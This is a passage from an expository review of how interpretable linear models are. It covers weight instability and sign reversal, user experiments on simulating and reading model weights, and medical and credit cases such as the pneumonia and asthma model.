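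The counts were much lower in a breast cancer dataset with 536 patients and 17,322 genes, where the models predicted the activity of the gene BRCA1. A typical local model selected 94 genes, but only about 15 of them remained in more than 90% of the refits. Most of the genes on the original list could have dropped out in a slightly different fit, so the list doesn't reliably show which genes matter for a patient.

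These percentages depend on how much noise the analyst adds. Craig and colleagues add as much as they can without raising the typical prediction error by more than 5%. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a small change in one training case's outcome can change a feature's selection probability only slightly. This is also true of an ordinary lasso with added noise. A single lasso fit may still add or drop a feature after a tiny change in the data, but the proportion of noisy fits that include the feature changes gradually.

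Counting how often each feature is selected does not solve the problem of near-duplicates, though. Suppose two features are equally good and the lasso picks one of them at random in each refit. Each will be selected in about 50% of refits. An analyst who keeps only features selected in more than 80% of refits will drop both, even though every refit included one of them. Hu and Yang also note that stability selection struggles when features are strongly correlated.

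### Adding a feature to reverse a sign

Hu and Yang are mainly concerned with analysts who add a feature on purpose to get the sign they want. For standardized features, the omitted-variable formula shows when this works. Suppose a model has a single feature x, and an analyst adds another feature v. The weight of x becomes negative if:

(correlation of x and v) × (correlation of v and the target) > correlation of x and the target

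If x has a correlation of only 0.1 with the target, adding a feature that has a correlation of 0.4 with both x and the target is enough to flip the sign of x's weight, because 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is more than 0.1. If x has a correlation of 0.5 with the target, the product of the added feature's two correlations has to exceed 0.5, which requires much stronger correlations, such as 0.75 with both.

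Hu and Yang prove that for almost any dataset and any pattern of weight signs, there are possible features that would produce that pattern and make the weights statistically significant. An analyst's chance of finding such a feature approaches 100% as they search through more candidates, provided the candidates are varied enough.

How many candidates are enough depends heavily on the data. In a simulation, Hu and Yang imagined an analyst working for a food company. The company's product and dietary fat both increase a health risk, but the analyst wants the product to have a negative weight while fat keeps its positive one. The candidates were columns of random numbers with no connection to health. When the product and fat had a correlation of 0.1, the search succeeded this often:

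| People in the data | True weight of product and fat | 1 million candidates | 100 million candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 95% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 56% | 89% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 8% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

Multicollinearity made the weights easier to reverse. With 100 people, true weights of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.9 between product and fat, one million candidates were enough in 55% of simulations and 100 million were enough in 76%. But with 100 people, hardly any of the reversed weights were statistically significant. The theorem guarantees success only with unlimited candidates, and in a larger dataset with clear effects, even 100 million may be far too few.

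Real candidate features are often correlated with the features already in the model, which makes it easier for an analyst to change a weight by adding one. Hu and Yang used data on gene activity in the eyes of 120 rats. In a model with 17 features, one gene measurement had a weight of −0.018. They searched 19,007 other measurements and found one that changed this weight to 0.214 when added to the model. The new weight was significant at the 10% level, and the larger model scored better on a standard criterion for comparing models.

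This sign change is less alarming than it looks. The original weight had a standard error of 0.119, so there was no evidence that it was negative, and the search created only weak evidence that it was positive. The same is true of the other example, in which a weight changed from −0.010, with a standard error of 0.109, to 0.193.

A reader can't detect the manipulation from the published model, because it fits the data well and others can reproduce it from the same data. Hu and Yang suggest checking whether feature-selection methods would also select the added feature. In their rat example, three methods never selected it in 50 attempts. They warn that this check is inconclusive if the methods select a close substitute. Refitting the model on independent data is a more direct test, since a chance correlation is unlikely to recur.

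Analysts can also produce such reversals without meaning to, simply by trying different features until the results seem plausible.

### Fitting every model

Researchers can fit a model with every possible combination of optional features and see how a weight varies. Ten optional features give 1,024 possible models. In 2015, Chirag Patel, Belinda Burford and John Ioannidis used data from a large American health survey to estimate how various factors were associated with mortality, adjusting for every possible combination of a set of other variables. For some factors, the direction of the association depended on which variables they adjusted for.

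Economists have long had trouble with unstable weights when explaining why some countries grow faster than others. According to Hu and Yang, Ross Levine and David Renelt showed in 1992 that the signs of the weights often depend on which other features a model includes. In 2004, Xavier Sala-i-Martin and colleagues compared 67 candidate features using nearly 89 million regressions, which they combined with a Bayesian method that gives more influence to models that fit better. Only half of the 18 leading features changed sign in more than 2% of the draws from the combined results, so the leading features were steadier than the earlier finding might suggest.

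All these models are fitted to the same data, so the differences between their weights don't come from drawing a new sample. Not all the differences are errors, as the two vaccination weights in the invented flu data showed. A search through all combinations of features will also include models that no expert would defend, such as one that adjusts for a consequence of the factor under study. The range of weights therefore shows how much they depend on the choice of features, but it is not a margin of error for any one effect.

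### Giving many analysts the same data

The range across every possible model may exaggerate the problem, because experts might agree that only some of those models are reasonable. One way to check is to give many experts the same data and the same question, as Nate Breznau and colleagues did in a 2022 study. They asked teams of researchers to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Breznau and colleagues also recorded each team's decisions, but these explained little of the variation.

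This design is the closest to actual research because the teams choose the features, the preprocessing, the cases to include and the type of model. For the same reason, it is hard to tell which choice changed a result. Some teams may also have measured slightly different things under the same name.

The sign-change rate of 0 to 4% in the student data is compatible with the wide disagreement between Breznau's teams. Ma and Zhang kept the features, preprocessing and model the same and replaced at most a fifth of the students at a time. Breznau's teams shared the data and the hypothesis but could change almost everything else. A larger sample would reduce the variation that comes from replacing students, but it would not make the teams choose the same model.

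## Experiments with people who simulate or use models

Some researchers have asked people to work through a model's calculations, because operation counts can't show how often people make mistakes. Others have tested whether people make better use of a model's predictions when they can see its weights.

### Working through a model by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,000 online participants a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network to work through. The data were artificial and the features had letters instead of names, so participants couldn't use knowledge of the subject. Each model had two, three or five features. The researchers dropped a planned ten-feature version after a pilot study showed it would take too long. They analysed the answers of the 930 people who solved a simple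 addition problem and said they had really tried.

The tree looked like a flow chart. The logistic regression came as a worksheet with one line per feature. On each line, participants filled in the feature's value and multiplied it by the printed weight. They added up the lines and the constant, typed a formula into a search engine to turn the total into a probability, and answered yes if the probability was at least 0.5. They could have skipped the formula, because the probability is at least 0.5 exactly when the total is at least zero. The network's worksheet repeated this layout for every unit, with one page per layer.

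Participants then had to give the model's answer after a small change to one feature. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. Someone who guessed would have a 50% chance of being right on each question.

| Correct answers out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Changed input | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
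| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

People did better with logistic regression than with the network on the changed input and on both questions together. On the original input alone, which is the test of simulatability, the difference was not statistically significant. Slack and colleagues multiplied every p-value by 28, the number of tests they had considered, which gave 1.3 for this comparison. Without that strict correction, the p-value would be about 0.05, so the data are compatible with a small advantage for logistic regression. The same correction is why the network's 54% on the changed input does not count as better than guessing.

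The scores for logistic regression are low for a model that people call transparent, especially as the worksheet led participants through every step. If everyone who could not simulate the model guessed instead, a score of 64% means that only about 27% of participants simulated it. The same calculation gives 54% for the tree and 20% for the network. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may not have understood the worksheets.

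Logistic regression had a clearer advantage once the input changed. Of the people who got the original input right, 72% also got the changed one right with logistic regression, compared with 61% with the network. This fits the algebra, because if a feature with a weight of 0.2 falls by 4, the total falls by 0.8, and a person needs only one multiplication to see whether the total is still positive.

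In a network, the change has to pass through every layer. In the example that Slack and colleagues give, feature *a* changes from −85 to −89. Two of the three units in the first layer rise and the other stays at zero. In the second layer, one unit has weights of zero, so the change doesn't affect it, while the other two have negative weights and fall further below zero. All three still output zero, so the model's answer remains no. Participants spent much less time on the changed input than on the original one, so most of them probably did not recalculate every layer.

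That example has two hidden layers with three units each, although the text of the paper describes a single hidden layer of three units. With two features, the network has 25 parameters if it has two hidden layers and 13 if it has one, while the logistic regression has three. Both versions are much smaller than networks used in practice, yet some participants needed more than 30 minutes to simulate one.

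We also can't tell from the experiment whether networks are hard to simulate because they are networks or because they need more steps, since every network required more operations than every logistic regression. If the networks had two hidden layers, the largest one needed 27 multiplications, as many as a logistic regression with 27 features, but nobody was asked to simulate a logistic regression that large. People took longer when there were more operations for all three kinds of model, but they clearly made more mistakes only for decision trees. Slack and colleagues cite similar results from Lage and colleagues, who tested sets of rules on 900 people and found that complexity slowed them down without detectably reducing their accuracy.

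### How people read weights without a worksheet

People do not work through a weighted sum line by line on their own. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 24 students to think aloud while predicting how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. To help them predict, each student saw an approximation of the network, either a decision tree or the weights of a logistic regression.

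Some students multiplied the weights roughly and left out the small terms. Others judged which way the total would go without multiplying, by looking at whether the values of a few features were high or low and whether their weights were positive or negative. These students ignored the size of the weights at first and adjusted their sense of what mattered as they saw more of the network's answers. Rough methods are often good enough for a yes/no answer, because only the sign of the total matters. They fail when the total is close to zero, and one student found the exact calculation too complicated in those cases.

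The students also had to change one feature to reverse the network's answer. Those who calculated usually picked the feature with the largest weight and divided the total by that weight. With a total of 290 and a weight of 90 on a mushroom's height, one student worked out that the height had to fall by a little over 3. Dividing is the right way to find the size of the change, but the largest weight is a poor guide to which feature to change, because a weight's size depends on the feature's units.

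Rawshan and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 340 people, each of whom made 40 predictions and 40 changes. Participants saw a tree, weights or a mixture of the two, and did some of the trials from memory. The researchers chose cases so that the tree and the weights each agreed with the network 90% of the time, so anyone who applied the weights correctly would have scored 90%.

In the mushroom task, people who could see the weights predicted the network's answer correctly in 65.6% of trials, compared with 78.7% for people who could see the tree. In the wine task, when people worked from memory, those given the weights were correct in 72.3% of trials, compared with 63.9% for those given the tree. Rawshan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the less linear relationships in the mushroom data and partly to the slightly smaller mushroom tree. They also reviewed earlier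 experiments and found that neither rules nor weights consistently did better.

People who learned from a tree did much worse when they could not see it, but people who learned from weights did about equally well with and without them. Rawshan and colleagues conclude that weights are easier to remember. That may be true, but the result could also mean that many people hardly used the weights even when they could see them. Their score of 65.6%, where 90% was possible, suggests that the weights did not help them much.

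Half the participants who saw weights saw three and half saw six, which made no significant difference. Three more weights may not add much work for people who judge by a few features and their signs. The results come only from people who passed a simple test of whether they had understood the explanations. Another 300 people, almost half of those who started, failed the test and are not in the analysis.

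Changing the network's answer was harder than predicting it. With wines, people who had seen weights succeeded in 43.6% of trials and people who had seen a tree in 26.8%. The weights only approximated the network, so a participant could calculate the right change for the linear model and still fail to change the network's answer. These results are therefore not directly comparable with the proof that a computer can quickly find the smallest change that alters a linear classifier's answer. Weights may be easier to use when the linear model itself makes the decisions.

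### Long sums and nested functions

A survey on reading formulas suggests why a weighted sum might be easier to follow than other calculations of the same length. For *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) collected 2,672 answers from 334 people recruited through universities, Twitter and an online mathematics forum. In one question, respondents chose the approximate value of (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28 from four options. (The answer is −41.) Other questions were about how a formula behaves as one variable changes, for instance whether it always has a value.

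They combined correctness and confidence into a single score and fitted a linear model that predicts it from four properties of a formula:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings of non-arithmetic operations

Size is the number of variables, constants and operations. Non-arithmetic operations include sines, cosines and roots. Adding a feature to a weighted sum adds a weight, a variable, a multiplication and an addition. These four elements lower the predicted score by 0.2 points each, and the two operations lower it by a further 0.5 points each, for a total of 1.8 points. Taking the sine of an existing sine adds one non-arithmetic operation and one nesting, which lowers the score by 8.6 points. By this measure, nesting one more function makes a formula harder to read by about as much as adding five features.

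This supports the idea that people find addition easier than composition, and a deep network is a long chain of compositions. Applying the numbers to networks would be a mistake, though, because the survey's formulas were short and randomly generated, and none included a cut-off at zero, which is much simpler than a sine. The fitted model also explains only about half of the variation in scores. Virgolin and colleagues pooled the questions on simulatability with those on how a formula behaves, so the results can't show whether length and nesting matter differently for the two.

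### The same predictions with visible or hidden weights

Someone who uses a model at work rarely has to calculate its predictions, because a computer has already done so. The hope is that seeing the weights will help this person to know when to rely on the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model:

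price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants saw these numbers, while others saw only the model's predictions. Two more groups had a model with eight features, again with its weights either visible or hidden. This model kept the numbers above and added weights for six more features, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment. With one exception, the researchers used only apartments for which the two models' predictions matched to the nearest $100,000, so any differences between the groups came from what people saw of the model. The "black box" was also a linear model, so the experiment tested the value of seeing weights and did not compare linear models with neural networks.

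In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then assessed twelve new ones. Four groups guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. A fifth group had no model.

People who saw two weights were the best at guessing the model's predictions. People who saw eight were the worst, behind even those who saw none. Their own price estimates were also the furthest from both the model's predictions and the actual prices. In a second experiment, 750 people saw the same apartments at a tenth of the price, and the pattern was the same. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but it would be surprising if chance produced the same result twice on all three measures.

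They suggest that eight visible weights overloaded people with information. Yet participants could have come close to the model's prediction for each of the ten typical test apartments using only bathrooms and square feet. The other six features together never changed the prediction by more than about $75,000, and predictions ranged from roughly $600,000 to $2 million. This is hard to see from the list of weights, because their importance depends on the units and on how much the terms cancel out.

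One of the eight weights may also have made people distrust the model. The total number of rooms had a negative weight because it is correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Someone who reads each weight as the effect of its feature would conclude that adding rooms to an apartment lowers its price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say this might have confused people or looked like an error, and led them to follow the model less closely. If so, people did badly partly because they interpreted a weight without considering the other features, and a list of eight weights without such a surprise might have done less harm.

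Having few, visible weights did not help people use the model's predictions either. On typical apartments, people who saw a model with two visible weights followed it no more closely than people whose model had eight hidden weights. Following the model would have helped them, because its predictions were better on average than their own estimates. In the first experiment, people with two visible weights said they were slightly more confident in the model, but they did not act on that confidence, and the difference in confidence did not appear in the second experiment.

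The third experiment used another measure of how much people rely on advice. Its 1,000 participants estimated all the prices before they knew that there would be a model, and could then revise their estimates. The researchers calculated:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

A person who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice again did not differ detectably between the model with two visible weights and the model with eight hidden ones. Telling people that the predictions came from a human expert made no detectable difference either.

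A pilot for this experiment did find one effect of visible weights. Participants gave a first estimate of each apartment's price just before seeing the model's prediction, and those with two visible weights gave first estimates closer to that prediction. They had probably learned from earlier apartments how much a bathroom and a square foot each added to the predicted price. This is good evidence that people can learn a very small linear model and apply it to new cases.

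### Overlooking the model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included two apartments that the model would overprice. The first had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. The second was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the model priced at about $1.5 million. The model added $350,000 for the third bathroom, which an attentive person should suspect is too much for a one-bedroom apartment.

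People who could see the weights were worse at correcting the model's overestimate of the three-bathroom apartment's price. Their estimates stayed closer to the model's prediction in both of the first two experiments. The evidence is weaker for the two-bathroom apartment, where their estimates were not detectably closer to the model's prediction, though an unplanned analysis found that they were further from the actual price. People without any model made the best estimates for this apartment.

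In the third experiment, the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations:

- **Anchoring.** In the first two experiments, participants saw their own guess of the model's prediction while estimating the price. People with visible weights could guess the high prediction correctly, and this high number may have pulled their estimate up. People with hidden weights tended to assume that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower. In the third experiment, everyone saw their own first estimate of the price instead.
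- **Inattention.** People who were busy with the weights may not have noticed the extra bathrooms. Those who had to estimate the price first, without a model, had already looked at each apartment closely.

The fourth experiment tested the second explanation on 800 people, using only the two-feature model. Participants didn't have to guess the model's prediction, which removed the anchor. Half of them were told in red text that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without this message, people who could see the weights again stayed closer to the model's excessive predictions. With it, estimates improved overall and no longer differed detectably between people who could see the weights and people who couldn't.

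So inattention probably explains much of the effect, though "information overload" seems too strong a term for a model with only two weights and a constant. People may also stop looking for problems once they can see how the model reached a price, since three bathrooms at $350,000 each account for most of it. The red message would have helped in that case too. But seeing the calculation doesn't seem to have made people trust the model in general, because they didn't follow it more closely on typical apartments.

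These results count against the claim that transparency lets people catch a model's errors, at least when they are busy and haven't been told what to look for. The weights can still help with this. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves used the weight of $350,000 per bathroom to work out which apartments the model would overprice, and they point out that this would have been much harder with a black box. Their participants only judged one apartment after another, which is a different task from checking a model for weaknesses before anyone uses it.

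The researchers recommend warning users about unusual cases, asking them for an estimate before showing the model's prediction, and perhaps hiding the weights until users request them. The experiments support the first two recommendations more directly than the third, which the researchers did not test.

### Judging which model is better

People may also look at weights to decide whether a model is any good. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people to compare pairs of models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings in New York. One model in each pair had learned from New York listings, and the other was less accurate because it had learned from Los Angeles listings. Participants had to pick the more accurate model using bar charts of how much each feature mattered. Depending on the group,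 the bars came from ridge regression, lasso, SHAP scores for a black-box model, or a random number generator.

| Source of the bars | Correct choices with 19 numeric features | Correct choices with eight more features, mostly categories |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Dinu and colleagues report that ridge regression did best, other things being equal, but worst on the larger dataset, which had extra features. Their statistical model has a separate term for ridge regression on the larger dataset, so the main term for ridge probably describes only the smaller one, just as the weight on HIV described people aged zero in a model that included the product of HIV and age. On the smaller dataset, people did better with the weights of a ridge regression than with random bars, but by less than six percentage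 points. On the larger one, they did better with random bars.

Random bars contain no information, so something else must explain the 60.2%. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people chose the model with the smaller error on the listing they were shown, despite instructions not to. That rule gives the right answer for six of the ten listings in the larger dataset and five of the ten in the smaller one. People in the other groups may have done the same, which makes it hard to know how much anyone learned from the bars.

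The number of bars, which varied from one to 19, had no detectable effect. Two visible weights had an advantage over eight in the apartment experiments, but picking the better of two models requires no arithmetic, so extra bars add little work for the reader. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06 in log-odds. If this interval is for the effect of each extra bar, going from one bar to 19 could lower a 50% success rate to 37% or raise it to 75%.

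Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested the common claim more directly in *It's Just Not That Simple*, a study of models for public policy. They compared models that people usually call interpretable with black boxes and did not find the interpretable ones easier to explain to people. According to a review, *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), the measures included whether people could predict a model's output, whether they could name its key features and how well they felt they understood it. Bell and colleagues suggest that interpretable models have their own weaknesses and that extra information about a model can confuse people, which fits the results for eight visible weights.

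People can learn to predict a model's typical output from examples or a post-hoc explanation without being able to work through the calculation, so these results do not mean that the black boxes were transparent. If black boxes and linear models are equally easy to predict in this way, the advantage of linear models is that a reader can get exact information from the weights, though many readers may never use it.

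### Whether people understand what a weight means

In nearly all of these tasks, participants predict what a model will output or judge how good it is. They can succeed and still misunderstand every weight. The person who multiplies *a* by 0.2 on a worksheet learns nothing about the meaning of 0.2, because *a* doesn't stand for anything. The formula survey's questions about decomposability concerned how an output behaves as one variable changes, which also requires no knowledge of what the variable is.

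Smaller studies give some hints about meaning. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), participants estimated house prices, salaries or the energy use of buildings using various explanations. One participant thought the linear regression was reasonable, but less technical participants struggled with its weights. Another objected to the weight on education in a salary model, arguing that nobody cares about a degree after 25 years of work.

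This participant checked a weight against knowledge of the world, as advocates of linear models hope people will. The objection may still have been wrong, because the weight could reflect something that the other features do not capture, such as the type of job.

Plots may be easier to understand than numbers. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a study in which 25 people, from novices to experts, read plots of how each feature affects a prediction. They answered 83.2% of five warm-up questions about an artificial model correctly. This is better than most of the scores for weights above, but the figures are not directly comparable because the questions were different and the participants had instructions on how to read the plots. The study also compared two kinds of additive model, but everyone saw them in the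 same order.

Most of the larger experiments used members of the public who had no stake in the result and spent less than an hour on it. A doctor or loan officer who works with one model for years might learn its weights well and recognize unusual cases without a warning message. They would also have beliefs about what each feature does, which could make misreadings more persistent. None of the experiments with linear models used more than a few dozen features, and the only networks that people had to work through by hand had a handful of hidden units.

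Researchers could use the apartment model as a simple test of whether people understand a weight. They could show participants its negative weight on the total number of rooms and ask how the prediction differs between two apartments that have the same size, bedrooms and bathrooms but not the same number of rooms. They could then ask whether an owner would raise an apartment's value by knocking two rooms into one, which participants can't work out from the weight, although they can work out the difference in predictions.

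## Linear models in medicine and credit: engineered features and misread weights

People who build linear models for hospitals and lenders seldom have features as plain as bathrooms and square feet. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* argues that linear models often need engineered features, and bases this on a study by Lipton and two colleagues of a children's intensive care unit.

### Engineering features for intensive care

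Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016), in *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, trained models to recognize 128 diagnoses from the records of 10,401 hospital stays. The records contained 13 measurements, such as heart rate, blood pressure and glucose, in hourly steps. Nurses record heart rate about once an hour, but a glucose test requires drawing blood and happens about once a day, so the records have many gaps.

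Their main model was a recurrent network, which processes a record hour by hour and carries information forward. Its inputs were the 13 measurements and, for each one, a yes/no feature that marked missing values. Logistic regression needs the same number of features for every patient, so it received three 12-hour stretches of each stay, 936 features in total.

The researchers then engineered features by hand. For each of the 13 measurements, they computed 12 summaries, including the maximum, the average and the slope of a fitted line. They added eight features about missing values, such as how often the measurement switched between present and missing. They did this for the whole stay and for three parts of it, which made 13 × (12 + 8) × 4 = 1,040 features.

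They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They also counted how many of each model's top ten suggestions were correct. The average patient had 2.24 diagnoses.

| Model | Features | AUC | Correct suggestions per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Raw | 0.824 | 1,045 |
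| Logistic regression | Engineered | 0.847 | 1,165 |
| Ordinary network | Raw | 0.842 | 1,082 |
| Ordinary network | Engineered | 0.867 | 1,202 |
| Recurrent network | Raw | 0.873 | 1,215 |

Engineered features closed a little under half of the gap in AUC between logistic regression and the recurrent network, and about 70% of the gap in correct suggestions. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* cites this as a case where linear models can approach recurrent networks only by giving up decomposability. The study itself reports only that the features significantly improved the linear model, and it identifies the ordinary network with engineered features as the model that came close to the recurrent network. On raw data, the ordinary network scored slightly below logistic regression with engineered features. So the results, which are now ten years old, favour a type of network designed for sequences,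 not networks in general.

Missing values in the records show why a linear model needs this help. Suppose it gives heart rate a weight of 0.02 and the feature for a missing heart rate a weight of 1.8. A missing heart rate then adds as much to the sum as a measured rate of 90, whatever the rest of the record contains. A recurrent network can treat a missing value differently for a patient who has gone for a walk and one who is having an emergency.

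Some of the 1,040 features, such as the highest heart rate in the first 12 hours, are easy to understand, but others are not, such as the standard deviation of the missing-value marks, which is largest when a measurement is missing exactly half the time. Even simple features can be hard to interpret together. For example, the features include a patient's first measurement, last measurement and the difference between them. The difference can't change while the other two stay the same, so its weight can't be read as the effect of changing it alone. Without the researchers' ridge penalty, the weights on these three features would not be unique.

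The linear model is also large, with about 133,000 weights for the 128 diagnoses, compared with roughly 227,000 parameters in the recurrent network. For a single diagnosis, a person would still have far less to calculate with the linear model, because it needs only 1,040 multiplications, while the network reuses most of its weights every hour.

Logistic regression scored 0.819 with only the engineered features about gaps and 0.820 with only the raw measurements. The weights on the gap features reflect which tests the doctors chose to order. Lipton and colleagues warn that a hospital that acts on such a model may change how doctors treat patients and so make the model's predictions wrong.

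### Rudin's reply and later benchmarks

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She argues that when data are structured and the features have natural meanings, simple models such as logistic regression often perform about as well as neural networks once the data have been preprocessed. She excludes images and speech, where the raw inputs are pixels and sound.

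She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The researchers gained much more by examining the results, correcting the data and trying again, which is easier with an interpretable model. She also cites a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models did as well as black boxes on the data, and one of them won a prize.

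Rudin suggests a reason for this. A limited dataset usually can't single out one best model, so many different models may be almost equally accurate. The larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This argument makes her claim plausible, but she presents it as a hypothesis, and the simple model may not be linear.

Rudin and Lipton disagree less than it seems. Rudin makes her comparison "after preprocessing", and like Lipton she expects people to construct features as part of their work. They disagree about whether those features will still be meaningful, and the answer may differ for power cables and for intensive care.

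Research on pneumonia supports her claim about interpretable models better than it supports linear ones. According to Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, neural networks beat logistic regression by 0.86 to 0.77 in AUC on one dataset from the 1990s, and by about 0.02 on another. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues reported new results for the second dataset and for one on which patients return to hospital within 30 days:

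| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model with one curve per feature | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with curves and some pairs of features | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Additive models matched or beat the tree ensembles, while logistic regression came last on both datasets. On the pneumonia dataset, logistic regression used ranges that medical experts drew up, such as ages 64 to 68. When Caruana and colleagues gave the best additive model the same kind of ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, so the ranges may explain much of the difference between that model and logistic regression.

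The 2026 benchmark by Billa and colleagues shows a similar pattern on more datasets. Across 137 regression datasets, plain linear regression and the lasso were among the least accurate of nine methods, and an additive model was the most accurate. Adding powers and products of the features moved the lasso into the second-best group but made its equations much longer. Its ranking also fell when the test data differed systematically from the training data. These results fit Lipton's trade-off, because the linear model gained accuracy from features that made it harder to interpret.

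On 79 classification datasets, the methods' performance mostly overlapped. The additive model had a slight lead, but logistic regression was not clearly worse than most of the others. The benchmark included no conventional deep networks, so it can't show how far linear models fall behind them. Billa and colleagues cite a separate comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, mostly of additive models, as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

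### Whether users understand the features

In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) describe what happened when people without training in machine learning had to use a model's features. In one of their five projects, social workers used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. The score came from a lasso regression with more than 400 features, which people had selected and labelled in ordinary language. The social workers also saw how much each feature contributed to the score.

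Most of their confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation. One label read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". In another case, the model lowered its risk estimate because two parents' dates of birth were missing. An expert understood the label but could not imagine how missing dates would protect a child. The weight may have reflected how staff filled in the records.

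Zytek and colleagues list several properties that a feature may need, depending on who uses it:

| Property | What the user can do | Example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Recognize the words and codes | "x12" |
| Human-worded | Read it as they would say it themselves | "Color is blue: TRUE" |
| Understandable | Reason about it as something real | The logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | See why it might relate to the outcome | Missing dates of birth |
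| Trackable | Trace the value back to raw data | A filled-in value with no mark |
| Simulatable | Recalculate the value from raw data | "Test grade over time", with no formula |

Different users need different features. The social workers had too much information, so Zytek and colleagues suggest combining reports of physical, sexual and emotional abuse into one total. With a linear model, software can do this exactly by adding the three contributions. But in another project, clinicians predicting complications after heart surgery found some averages harder to interpret than the original signal. The summaries in the intensive-care study might have disappointed them too, even those with clear names.

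This is good evidence that a linear model with readable labels can still confuse its users, but the same features would be just as puzzling in a network. The paper doesn't report how often people misunderstood a feature, and such measurements are rare. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features and found only one that measured interpretability directly by testing users. That study asked 35 people to calculate a feature's value from its formula.

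### Asthma and the risk of death from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit them to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. One of their models, a set of if-then rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana, describes how the team asked doctors about this rule. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma so dangerous that these patients probably went straight into hospital, or even intensive care. The treatment lowered their risk of death to below average.

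The logistic regression and the 2015 additive model both learned the same pattern, which appeared in the regression as a negative weight on asthma. Nobody seems to have observed the pattern directly in the neural networks. Caruana and colleagues write that the networks had "certainly" learned it, but Caruana (2017) says "probably" in slides for a later talk. The team could have checked by switching the asthma feature on and off and comparing the predictions.

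But the team would have needed to suspect asthma first. They knew several ways to remove the asthma problem from a network, such as retraining it without asthmatics, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else was wrong. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive more aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. A doctor can read through a full list of rules or weights and notice a problem that nobody had thought to test for.

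This is the best argument for readable models in the medical cases. The negative weight on asthma is misleading about asthma, but it correctly shows that the model would make doctors less likely to admit asthmatics. The doctors used their own knowledge to reject what they read in the model. Unlike the participants in the apartment-price experiments, this team was reviewing a model before anyone used it.

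A linear model is also easy to repair. The team could change the weight on asthma to zero or a positive number and leave the other weights alone. If they instead deleted the feature and refitted the model, related features such as wheezing might take on part of its weight, as the omitted-variable formula shows. Doctors would have to choose the positive number, because the team could not estimate it from data in which most of the asthmatics had received intensive treatment.

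Whether the pneumonia model needs repair depends on its purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the original version correct for insurers, who want to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive. A doctor deciding what care to give needs the repaired version.

However, people can overlook problems even in readable models. The 2015 additive model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The researchers on the original project had not recognized either pattern, though they had chosen logistic regression because people could read it.

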